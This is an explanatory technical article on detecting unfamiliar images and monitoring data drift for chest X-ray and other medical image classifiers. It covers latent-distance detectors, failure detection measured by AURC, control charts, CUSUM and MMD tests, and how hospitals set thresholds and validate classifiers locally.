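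Testing on separate images from the same OOD collection removes this luck, but the detector is still adapted to that collection. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their detectors on one portion of the near-OOD datasets and tested them on another. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's layer weights were learned from the tuning images. In the cell benchmark, most of the tuning sets differed from the training images in scanner or staining, so the learned weights could favour layers sensitive to those differences.

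Its scores of 0.986 and 0.998 on the two microscope scanners are still informative, because the tuning images included no cell images from those two scanner sets. The detector was tuned on examples of other equipment changes and generalised to these. This is harder than recognising a known collection, but easier than detecting a new scanner without any examples of OOD images. A developer could do something similar with X-rays by tuning a detector on images from several outside machines and testing it on others. The tuning set should exclude every image from the test machines, since including even some would mean testing the detector on equipment it was tuned on.

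Tuning a detector on artificial changes requires no outside images, but the results depend on which change is used. The layer weights that worked best for a grey square made a white ring harder to detect, although both were simple objects in the same X-rays.

### Small details in foundation-model embeddings

Embeddings from a foundation model do not depend on how a developer trained the diagnostic classifier, but a single embedding for the whole image can still lose small details. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, tested five foundation models "frozen", or without further training. Some had been trained on medical images and others on everyday photographs.

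A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a feature vector for each patch. It also produces one summary vector for the whole image, which developers often use as the embedding. Muthyala and colleagues took chest X-rays from three large collections and made tiny changes, such as adding dots or blurring a small square. They then trained a linear classifier on the models' feature vectors to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

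The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524 with the summary vectors, but close to 1 with only the vectors of the patches that contained the change. The patch vectors therefore encoded the change, and the models lost it when they combined the patches. Averaging all the patch vectors did not make the smallest blurs detectable either, because it dilutes a change in a single patch.

The same models had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.913 for diseases that affect a larger part of the chest, so a developer who tested only on those diseases would not notice the loss. The researchers also tested the models on real calcifications, nodules and masses. Among lesions of the same type, the AUROC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones. When the researchers used only the patches inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion, the AUROC was at least 0.899 for every model and lesion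 type.

The result from Muthyala and colleagues suggests that an OOD detector using the summary vector could miss a small unfamiliar lesion, although they did not test one. Their linear classifier failed even with labelled examples of the change, which an OOD detector does not have. A distance-based detector could in principle pick up a change in the spread of the embeddings that a linear classifier cannot use, so the result makes success unlikely but not impossible.

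The smallest blurred squares, at 8 by 8 pixels, covered only 0.006% of a 1,024-by-1,024 image, while the 20-by-20-pixel laterality marker in the earlier example covers 0.8% of a 224-by-224 image. The summary vectors did better with larger blurred areas, so they may well preserve a marker. A new scanner usually affects every patch, and averaging would not dilute a change that all the patches share.

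A detector could score each patch separately and flag the image if any patch looks unfamiliar, but it would have to search the whole image because nobody would have marked where to look. If each of 1,000 patches had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the patches were independent, the detector would flag 63% of familiar images. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per patch, and a threshold that strict could miss the small lesion again.

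## Does a flag mean that the diagnosis is wrong?

A doctor who sees a flag on an X-ray will want to know whether to distrust the diagnosis. The flag alone cannot settle this, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | A patient at a training hospital has typical COVID-19 pneumonia, and the classifier reports it | A patient at the same hospital has COVID-19 but normal-looking lungs, and the classifier reports nothing |
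| **Unfamiliar image** | An X-ray from a new scanner clearly shows pneumonia, and the classifier reports it | Someone misfiles a knee X-ray, and the classifier reports a collapsed lung |

OOD detection tries to separate the rows of this table, and failure detection tries to separate the columns. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 familiar X-rays wrong and 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all the unfamiliar X-rays and none of the familiar ones, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. Its flags cover 20 of the 30 errors, but also 80 correct diagnoses, so its AUROC for failure detection is only 0.60. If the classifier got 50 of the unfamiliar X-rays wrong instead of 20, the AUROC for failure detection would be 0.74 with the same detector.

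With a perfect detector, the share of flagged diagnoses that are wrong equals the classifier's error rate on unfamiliar images. The detector does not measure that rate, and a hospital with a new scanner usually doesn't know it.

### A healthy patient from a third hospital

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that latent-space detectors test only whether the network's representation of an image is atypical. They therefore don't directly test whether the image comes from a new source either. An image from a new source can have a typical representation, and in a confounded dataset, such an image can be misdiagnosed without being flagged.

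Take an invented COVID-19 classifier whose negative training images all come from source A and whose positive ones all come from source B. Its embedding has two features. The first, $u$, measures the style of the image, such as its contrast and markers, and the second, $v$, measures the opacity of the lungs. The average embedding is (−2, −0.5) for source A and (2, 0.5) for source B, and within each source both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the embeddings are Gaussian and the two sources supply equal numbers of images, the most accurate classifier for these data computes

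$$P(\text{COVID-19}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4u + v)}}$$

It gives style four times as much weight as the lungs, because style separates the training images better.

Two new hospitals now use the classifier. Images from source C happen to look much like those from source B, perhaps because both hospitals have the same model of scanner. Images from source D have the same kind of style but far more of it. The detector uses Mahalanobis distance with the 95% cut-off of 2.45 from the earlier example:

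| Patient | Embedding | Distance from the nearest mean | Detector | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, source C | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.1 | accepts | 0.996 |
| COVID-19, source C | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | accepts | 0.998 |
| Healthy, source D | (5, −0.5) | 3.2 | flags | over 0.999 |
| COVID-19, source D | (5, 0.5) | 3.0 | flags | over 0.999 |

The classifier labels all four patients positive, and the detector doesn't separate the healthy patient from the sick one at either source. At source C, it accepts both images, so the doctor gets a confident false diagnosis of the healthy patient without a warning. At source D, it flags both images, including the one with the correct diagnosis.

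The result depends on how weakly the network responds to the lungs. If the average of $v$ were −2 for source A and 2 for source B, the image of the healthy patient from source C would land at about (1.5, −2), 3.5 from the nearest mean. The detector would flag it because it combines the style of one source with the lungs of the other. The same stronger response to the lungs would also correct the diagnosis, because the classifier would now give the lungs as much weight as the style and put the probability of COVID-19 at 12%.

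*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes the resulting errors as irreducible for methods that rely on the classifier's features. It adds that usually only a few features separate the OOD images from the rest, and that a developer cannot tell which ones without having seen such images. A distance that weights features by their spread in the training data may therefore give little weight to those few.

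Something similar happens with real images. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) plotted the latent space of a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. When they tested it on images from a New York cancer centre that had supplied no training images, some malignant lesions were deep inside the benign cluster. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data, and the network classified them as benign with high confidence. The plot reduces the latent space to three dimensions, so distances in it only roughly match those a detector would measure.

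Neither the invented classifier nor the skin lesions show how often a detector fails to flag a misdiagnosed image. DeGrave and colleagues showed that real COVID-19 networks depend on shortcuts, but they did not measure how far the misdiagnosed X-rays were from the training images. Many of those X-rays might have been far enough away for a detector to flag.

### Judging a detector by the errors it prevents

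Before the skin-lesion study, Jaeger and other colleagues had argued that researchers should judge detectors by how well they prevent errors. In most papers on OOD detection, the stated purpose is to prevent errors, but the tests measure whether the detector can tell two sets of images apart. Papers on misclassification and on uncertainty have the same purpose but use other tests, so results are hard to compare across these fields. Jaeger and colleagues also wanted tests to include realistic changes in the images and to assess the classifier and its warning score together, because a hospital uses both.

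They recommended a measure called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, sort the $n$ predictions from most to least trusted, find the error rate among the first $r$ for every $r$, and average these rates:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } r \text{ most trusted predictions}}{r}$$

Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the score ranks the wrong prediction as least reliable, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If the score ranks it as most reliable, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A classifier that makes no errors has an AURC of zero with any score. Either a better classifier or a better warning score can therefore lower the AURC, so a difference in AURC between two systems doesn't show which was responsible.

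Bungert and colleagues applied this approach to four medical tasks. They use "silent failure" for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. For chest X-rays, they pooled CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, trained a DenseNet-121 on the findings common to all three, and held out either ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert to represent new hospitals. They also made artificial changes to the images, such as blur, noise and altered brightness. These are the AURCs for five of the nine scores, in per cent:

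| Score | Familiar images | Artificial changes | Held-out collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Softmax confidence, averaged over dropout runs | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 14.7 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepGamblers reservation score | 19.4 | 26.5 | 32.8 |

The dropout score runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. It did best overall, but on the held-out chest collections it lowered the AURC by only one percentage point. The last three scores require extra training. DeVries and Taylor designed one of these to detect OOD images, but on the held-out collections it did slightly worse than plain softmax confidence. The team concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures.

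Results also reversed between similar tests. In the skin task, DeVries and Taylor's score performed best when the New York centre was held out, but fell behind other scores when a Barcelona hospital was held out. A developer who had tested it at only one of these sites would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt et al. had found much the same for images from the same source as the training data. Across six medical datasets, none of the advanced scores they tested consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors. They concluded that a method can improve OOD detection without improving the detection of ordinary mistakes. Bungert and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis or kNN distance, so their results show that wrong predictions are hard to find, but not whether those distances would find them.

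### Unfamiliar scans with good segmentations

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) did test a latent distance, the Mahalanobis detector of González and colleagues, on CT and MRI scans of several organs. One of the tests reused the González team's split of COVID-19 lung scans, including the two outside collections.

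The segmentation networks did worse on average on scans from new scanners or institutions, but still segmented some of these scans well. They also failed on some familiar scans, especially of COVID-19 lungs and kidney tumours. The kidney test contained no change of source, so even a perfect OOD detector would have had nothing to flag.

When Zenk and colleagues scored the methods on OOD detection, Mahalanobis distance came first on most datasets. When they scored the same methods by AURC, it was not among the best. The most consistent method trained five networks and compared their outlines of the same organ or lesion. For each of the ten pairs of outlines $A$ and $B$, it computed the Dice score, which measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1:

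$$\mathrm{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A low average means the networks disagree, so at least some of them must be wrong. The method fails when all five make the same mistake, as they did on one kidney scan, where they all labeled the same non-kidney tissue as kidney. It also requires five times as much training as a single network, whereas a Mahalanobis detector can use an existing network.

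The COVID-19 scans were a partial exception. Zenk and colleagues normally counted a segmentation as bad if it overlapped little with the doctors' outline. When they instead measured how far apart the two boundaries were, Mahalanobis distance ranked first in some of the repeated COVID-19 tests. Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure can therefore depend on how researchers define failure. The doctors who outlined one of the outside collections may also have used slightly different rules, so some of the apparent failures may have been differences between doctors.

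### Right for the wrong reason

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, asked both questions of latent distances in classification. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without a ruler in the picture, and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The OOD images were 478 others that did contain a ruler or an annotation. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images and for detecting wrong predictions:

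| Score and network | Skin, unfamiliar | Skin, wrong | Breast, unfamiliar | Breast, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis, VGG-16 | 0.725 | 0.578 | 0.725 | 0.522 |
| Softmax, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Softmax, VGG-16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.524 | 0.624 |

Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than softmax confidence at recognising unfamiliar images but worse at finding errors. On the breast images, it was hardly better than chance at finding errors. The gap between the two methods was small for skin lesions with ResNet-18. Softmax confidence was not a good warning of errors either, as it never scored above 0.67 in these tests. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the distance at an early layer, which suits detecting rulers and lettering. They report the same weakness at other layers but do not print those results.

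Their study also gives a reason not to judge detectors only by how well they catch errors. The team edited the ruler or annotation out of each image and ran the network again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler or annotation was present, but failure detection counts them as successes. When the team kept only predictions with high softmax confidence, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on OOD images.

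The classifier correctly diagnoses the COVID-19 patient from source C, but it would have given the same diagnosis if the lungs had been healthy. If the first hundred patients at that hospital all had COVID-19, the classifier and a confidence score that accepted all hundred diagnoses would both appear to work perfectly. The classifier would then wrongly diagnose the first healthy patient with COVID-19, with almost the same confidence.

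Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both kinds of score. In their trial, they first removed images with an unusual latent distance, then predictions with low confidence. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on a ruler or an annotation. However, the system withheld more answers than it would have with either score alone. It would still accept the prediction for the healthy patient from source C, because the image has a small latent distance and the prediction has high confidence.

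### Changes that the classifier ignores

A detector can also raise an alarm about a change that cannot possibly affect the diagnosis. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes for two public chest X-ray classifiers. The last layer of each network computes its 18 outputs from the 1,024-entry embedding $h$ as $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. If $\delta$ is a change for which $W\delta = 0$, then

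$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b$$

and every output stays the same. Only 11 of the 1,024 dimensions had a measurable effect on the outputs, which left 1,013 in which the embedding could move freely.

The team moved the embeddings of a set of X-rays in one of these directions and compared them with the originals. An alarm based on the embeddings went off in all six trials, and one based on five of the outputs never did. The first alarm was correct because the embeddings had changed, but the diagnoses were identical. The unfamiliar grain in the earlier two-feature example also changes the embedding without changing the diagnosis, because the classifier doesn't use the feature that measures it.

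Real changes to an image usually have some effect on the classifier's outputs. Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise or lowering the resolution. In a typical case, about 87% of the movement in latent space (measured by squared distance) had no effect on the five outputs. The other 13% did affect them, and that share is more than 25 times what a movement in a random direction would have produced. An unusual embedding therefore gives some reason to suspect that the outputs have changed too. The embedding alarm went off in 97% of the tests with altered images and the output alarm in 52%.

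The best predictor of the drop in performance depended on how performance was measured. A shift in the average output probabilities best predicted the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (0 or 1). A measure based on the embeddings best predicted the loss of AUROC, though the team treats that result as exploratory. All the signals compared groups of 200 images, so the study does not show how well a distance would predict an error for a single patient.

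### The same classifiers at three sites

In an external validation, Chapagai and colleagues tested the same DenseNet and vision transformer at the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, keeping the cut-offs they had chosen on NIH images. They found that a classifier can fail differently from one hospital to the next.

At Stanford, the DenseNet detected oedema in only one of the 121 X-rays that showed it. Its sensitivity, the share of affected patients it detected, fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although its AUROC for oedema was still 0.83. AUROC can stay high when sensitivity falls because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores drop by the same amount at a new hospital, the order stays the same, but nearly every patient's score may fall below the old cut-off.

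The change of hospital did not simply make every kind of answer less reliable. These are the DenseNet's error rates, where the second row follows from the study's counts:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive findings that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Share of negative findings that were wrong | 3.4% | 11.3% | 2.8% |

A positive finding was more likely to be wrong at the NIH, where the images were familiar, than at either new site. At Stanford, the main risk was that a negative finding would be wrong. Some of these differences come from the labels and the patients rather than the classifier. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made mistakes, while panels of radiologists labelled the other two collections. Several findings were also more common at Stanford, which makes positive findings more likely to be right and negative ones more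 likely to be wrong. But all of these causes affect whether a doctor can trust an answer, and flagging unfamiliar images would not have shown which answers to doubt.

The classifier's confidence gave a modest indication of whether a positive finding was correct. The team measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the classifier's logit and the logit at the cut-off. The margin separated correct from incorrect positive findings with AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.69 across both networks and all three sites. In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's positive findings were wrong, compared with 42% of the half with the largest margins.

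Heat maps added almost nothing. Chapagai and colleagues combined the margin with a second measure of confidence, then added how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest. When they fitted the combination on NIH images, their confidence intervals ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC at any site. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, adding the heat maps lowered the AUROC by 0.023. Maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong findings at the NIH but with right ones in Hanoi, so the rule learned at the NIH was backwards in Hanoi. The team suggests that the maps help so little because a confident false finding usually rests on something in the chest, just as a true one does.

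The study did not test latent distances, so it does not show whether they would add information beyond the margin. To do so, they would have to differ between right and wrong findings within one hospital. A detector could correctly flag every Stanford X-ray as coming from a new source without helping anyone choose which patients' results to check.

### Where nobody has measured the errors

The case for failure detection depends on somebody knowing which predictions are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues could calculate that the margin worked at Stanford and Hanoi only because radiologists had already labelled those images. A hospital that has just installed a classifier has no such labels, so it cannot calculate an AURC or tell whether the confidence scores are as reliable there as they were at the training hospital.

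An unfamiliarity flag is useful in that situation because it can signal, without any diagnoses from the new hospital, that the published accuracy may not apply to these images. At Stanford, a flag could have prompted someone to compare a sample of the results with radiologists' readings, which would probably have exposed the missed oedema. Identifying only the predictions with the smallest margins would not have revealed that the cut-off was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues recommend adjusting the cut-offs on local images before using a classifier at a new hospital.

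Badea and colleagues likewise argue that an alarm based on embeddings can justify checking how a hospital acquires and processes its images, even if the predictions have not changed. They reserve stronger responses, such as recalibrating the classifier or returning to an earlier version, for alarms designed to detect harm.

Flags are useful, but an image without one can still be misdiagnosed. The hospital at source C would see few flags because its images resemble those from source B, but the classifier would classify its healthy patients as positive. Even if the detector accepted every image, the hospital would need to compare the classifier's results with known diagnoses.

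## How would a hospital set the threshold and monitor incoming images?

A hospital with a detector has to decide how unusual an image must be before the detector flags it for someone to review. It also needs a plan for sudden increases in flagged images, which can mean that a scanner or its software has changed.

### Setting the threshold on local images

If a hospital sets the threshold to accept 95% of a sample of 100 normal local images, the false-alarm rate on later images will typically miss the 5% target by about two percentage points. For a hospital that takes 1,000 images a day, that is about 20 more or fewer false alarms a day than planned. With a sample of 1,000 images, the typical error falls to 0.7 points. The sample should also include images from every machine and ward that the classifier will serve. If it contained only images of outpatients who stood for their X-rays, the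 detector might flag most images taken at the bedside.

If a hospital supplied no training images, all its images come from a new source, and the detector may flag most of them at the developer's threshold. A threshold set to pass 95% of local images will do so whether or not the classifier works on them. It therefore makes sense to check the classifier's accuracy on local images before setting a local threshold. The hospital should then also rebuild the detector's reference, such as the class means and the covariance matrix, from local images. If it only raised the threshold, the detector might also accept images from a third hospital that are equally far from the original training data.

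### A day with 1,000 images

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays in a day, 980 of them ID and 20 from an unseen source. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would produce 49 false alarms. In Müller and Hein's tests on photographs, the original Mahalanobis distance caught about 57% of out-of-distribution images on average (an FPR@95 of 43%). At that rate, the detector would flag about 11 of the 20 unseen-source images and miss nine. Fewer than one in five of the 60 flags would be correct, and checking them all at two minutes each would take a radiologist two hours.

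More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the images comes from an unseen source, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those and a share $a$ of the ID images, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

A stricter or looser threshold changes both $s$ and $a$. If the distances of both groups followed bell curves of the same width, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.90 and give these results:

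| ID images accepted | False alarms | Unseen-source images caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 14 of 20 | 13% |
| 95% | 49 | 11 of 20 | 19% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 of 20 | 39% |

The hospital can have fewer false alarms or fewer missed images, but no threshold gives it both.

Now suppose the hospital replaces its only scanner, so all 1,000 images come from the new one. The same detector at the original threshold flags 570 of them. Every flag is correct because there are no ID images to cause false alarms, but the detector misses the other 430.

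The daily number of flags is more informative here than any single flag. On a normal day with 1,000 ID images, the detector raises about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the images are independent. The day with 20 unseen-source images would bring about 60, which could easily be chance, but a jump to 570 could not. Even a detector that caught only 10% of the new scanner's images, twice its false-alarm rate, would raise 100 flags instead of 50, enough to reveal the new scanner even though each flag is weak evidence about its own image.

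Daily counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because weekends and special clinics change the mix of patients. A hospital would need several weeks of its own counts to know what is normal.

### Control charts

Factories have long used statistical process control to distinguish ordinary variation in a product from a change that needs attention. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) applied it to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. For chest X-rays, they trained a network on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection to tell healthy images from abnormal ones, then averaged the feature vectors of the training images. They compared each new image's feature vector with this average, using either Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and equals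 1 when they point the same way.

They flagged an image if its score was more than three standard deviations from the mean score of the training images. Cosine similarity did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance at recognising images other than chest X-rays. These are the results of the method on three kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Unfamiliar images | Caught | Familiar images wrongly flagged |
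|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from PadChest | 85.2% | 17.4% |

If the scores followed a bell curve, three-standard-deviation limits would wrongly flag only 0.27% of familiar images. The actual rates were much higher, so a hospital should measure its false alarms on held-out images instead of relying on this figure. The rates also varied between tests, although the familiar images came from the NIH collection each time. One detector with fixed limits should give about the same rate in each test, so the set-up probably changed.

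The last row shows one of the few tests of a distance-based detector on chest X-rays from another hospital. PadChest includes lateral views and X-rays of children, so unless the team left these out, the detector may have flagged some images because of the view or the patient's age rather than the hospital. At these rates, the detector would catch 17 of the 20 unseen-source images on the illustrative day but raise 171 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

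To monitor a stream of images, Zamzmi and colleagues averaged the scores of each day's images. They tried the three-standard-deviation limits on these averages, and also a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations from day to day. If $x_i$ is the average similarity on day $i$ and $\mu_0$ is its normal value, the sum that detects a fall is

$$C_i = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{i-1} + (\mu_0 - x_i) - k\bigr)$$

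The allowance $k$ stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the chart raises an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds a limit $h$. Common choices are half a standard deviation for $k$ and four standard deviations for $h$. Suppose that a software update lowers the daily average by one standard deviation of its normal daily variation. Each day, the average then has a 2.3% chance of falling below the simpler chart's three-standard-deviation limit, so that chart takes about 44 days on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM rises by about half a standard deviation a day and raises an alarm after eight or nine days. However, it also raises more false alarms. On unchanged data, a CUSUM that watches for both rises and falls would raise one about every 170 days, compared with every 370 days for the simpler chart.

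The team simulated 60 days with 100 images each. In the first month, at most 1% of the images were unfamiliar. In the second, the share rose to 2–4% for images other than chest X-rays, and to 3–5% for CT slices in the wrong plane and for children's X-rays. The CUSUM detected the increase in images other than chest X-rays on the day it happened and the increase in CT slices after two days. The simpler chart didn't detect the CT increase until day 34. The CUSUM also detected the children's X-rays quickly, but it had already raised false alarms before the change. The team suggests that some of the children's images look very similar to those of adults. That would make children's images harder to detect, but it doesn't explain alarms on days with almost none of them.

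These simulations involved a few very different images a day, except in the test with children. Zamzmi and colleagues did not simulate a new adult hospital or scanner, so the results don't show how quickly the chart would detect one. They also see an advantage in control limits that adjust to incoming data. This would reduce false alarms, but the limits could also adjust to a gradual deterioration, and the chart could then fail to flag it.

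### Comparing two sets of X-rays

Averaging each day's scores discards information about how the embeddings vary. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole sets of embeddings. It uses a similarity between pairs of images, often

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2 / 2w^2}$$

which is close to 1 for neighbouring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The width $w$ sets how near counts as neighbouring. For a reference set of embeddings $x$ and a recent set $y$,

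$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the software mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

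Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, looked for data drift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They combined embeddings from an autoencoder with the 14 outputs of a diagnostic classifier. For each test, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with 30 days between the two periods.

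The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Over the same months, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over its findings, barely changed. This average measured only whether the classifier still recognised findings such as pneumonia, not how well it coped with COVID-19, because software had extracted the correct answers from radiology reports using 14 labels that didn't include COVID-19. The test may have detected a change in the mix of patients rather than the disease itself, because people with other illnesses were also staying away from hospitals.

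Part of the delay comes from the design, because the recent period must fill up with new images before it differs much from the reference period. The reference period also moves forward, so this version of the test could miss a change that happens slowly over a year, since two periods a couple of months apart would differ little.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial changes by adding more patients of one kind to sets of 4,000 images. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. They could not explain the difference and warn that such a monitor might protect some groups of patients better than others. When they added men, the test detected the change only at a 40% increase with 4,000 images, and not at all with 500. A hospital taking 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. COVID-19 was detectable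 with 500 images, so it must have changed the X-rays, or the mix of patients, much more than the extra men did.

Repeated testing also produces alarms by chance. A hospital that ran the test once a week and treated every p-value below 0.05 as an alarm would get two or three false alarms a year.

### COVID-19 pneumonia as a change in the group

In *Distribution-based detection of radiographic changes in pneumonia patterns*, Pereira, Rocha and colleagues (2024) asked whether sets of X-rays could reveal a new disease that single images could not. They used X-rays of patients from the Valencia region with suspected COVID-19 between April and June 2020. All the images showed signs of pneumonia, and 1,374 were from the COVID-positive group and 2,072 from the negative group. Both groups came from the same collection effort in the same months, which avoids the worst confounding of the early COVID-19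 datasets.

For single images, Mahalanobis distance from the negative group had an AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than chance. For sets of 50 images, the MMD separated all-positive sets from all-negative ones with an AUROC of 0.938. A feature that averages 0.3 standard deviations higher in COVID-19 patients, for example, would separate single patients with an AUROC of only 0.58. Its average over 50 patients would vary about seven times less, so it would separate sets of 50 with an AUROC of about 0.93. The improvement does not help diagnose individual patients, because the test gives one result for all 50.

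The monitor would also be slow to warn of a new pandemic. The AUROC fell to about 0.7 when 70% of the images in the changed sets were positive, and to chance when half were. The half-and-half test had only 24 cases to draw from, so the exact limit is uncertain. In a simulated outbreak, detection became feasible when about 80% of the pneumonia images showed COVID-19. By then, a hospital's doctors would probably have noticed the new disease. The simulation used a window of 100 images, which would take ten days to fill at a hospital with ten pneumonia X-rays a day. A person or another program would first have to pick out the X-rays with pneumonia.

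A change of image source was much easier to detect. Pereira and colleagues replaced the negative reference images with PadChest pneumonia X-rays from 2009 to 2017. Sets of 50 newer images could then be distinguished from the PadChest sets with an AUROC of 1.000, whether or not the patients had COVID-19. In the simulated stream, every set exceeded every alarm limit from the first day. The COVID-19 sets were still further from the reference than the negative sets, so a limit chosen on local images could have separated the two. With the standard limits, though, the alarm would have been on permanently, so a hospital could not have used it to detect COVID-19.

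Zamzmi and Pereira each simulated a stream of images from existing collections, and Kore's team analysed past images, so none of these three studies monitored a hospital's images as they arrived.

### Responding to a flag or an alarm

An isolated flag on an otherwise normal day concerns one patient, so the natural response is to have a radiologist read that X-ray without relying on the classifier. Where radiologists already read every X-ray, this adds little work, since the hospital only has to hide the classifier's answer. Where the hospital uses the classifier to decide which X-rays to read first, it can return flagged images to the ordinary queue.

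When a whole scanner has changed, it would be safer to suspend the classifier for that scanner and keep using it on the others. Referring only the flagged images is not enough, because the 430 unflagged images in the earlier example come from the same new scanner. Staff then have to look for a cause, such as a software update or a new protocol, because neither a CUSUM nor an MMD test identifies what changed.

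An alarm based on embeddings can go off when no diagnosis has changed, so suspending the tool after every alarm would be excessive. When Badea and colleagues tried to predict the rise in Brier score, three signals based on the classifier's outputs did better than guessing the average rise, but neither embedding signal did. A hospital could therefore monitor the outputs as well, and react more strongly when both the embeddings and the outputs change.

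Only local validation, which compares the classifier's answers with reliable diagnoses for local images, can show whether the change has made the classifier less accurate. This takes many images when a finding is rare. If 3% of patients have the finding, 500 consecutive X-rays will include about 15 affected patients. A classifier that detected 12 of the 15 would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. With 100 affected patients, the margin shrinks to about eight percentage points either way. Because reliable diagnoses are expensive to obtain, Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to collect them.

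A drift alarm can also show that a hospital's routine checks have become misleading. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month to match its patient mix. The measured error rate is about 9%. If women later make up 90% of its patients and the sample stays the same, the measured rate will still be about 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%.

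Recalibration is worthwhile if local validation shows that the classifier still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted, as happened with oedema at Stanford. A new cut-off can then restore much of the lost sensitivity. If the classifier gives healthy and sick patients nearly the same score because it has detected which scanner was used, a new cut-off will not help, and the hospital has to retrain or replace the classifier.

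Most of the researchers behind the control-chart study work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their paper is a proof of concept and does not set requirements for hospitals or manufacturers. Kore and colleagues cite the FDA's 2021 guiding principles as a reason to evaluate a model on the patients it will be used for and to monitor it afterwards.

### Testing a new scanner before deployment

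A hospital that is about to buy a scanner would prefer to know in advance whether its classifier will still work. Developers often test this by changing the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images, but a real scanner may change them in other ways. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, instead generate a picture of how the same patient might have looked on another machine:

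1. Train a variational autoencoder on images from several scanners, telling it which scanner produced each one. It needs no diagnoses.
2. Encode an X-ray from the familiar scanner.
3. Change the scanner label and decode the image from the same code, which should keep the anatomy and alter the appearance.
4. Run the classifier on the generated images and compare its performance with that on the originals.

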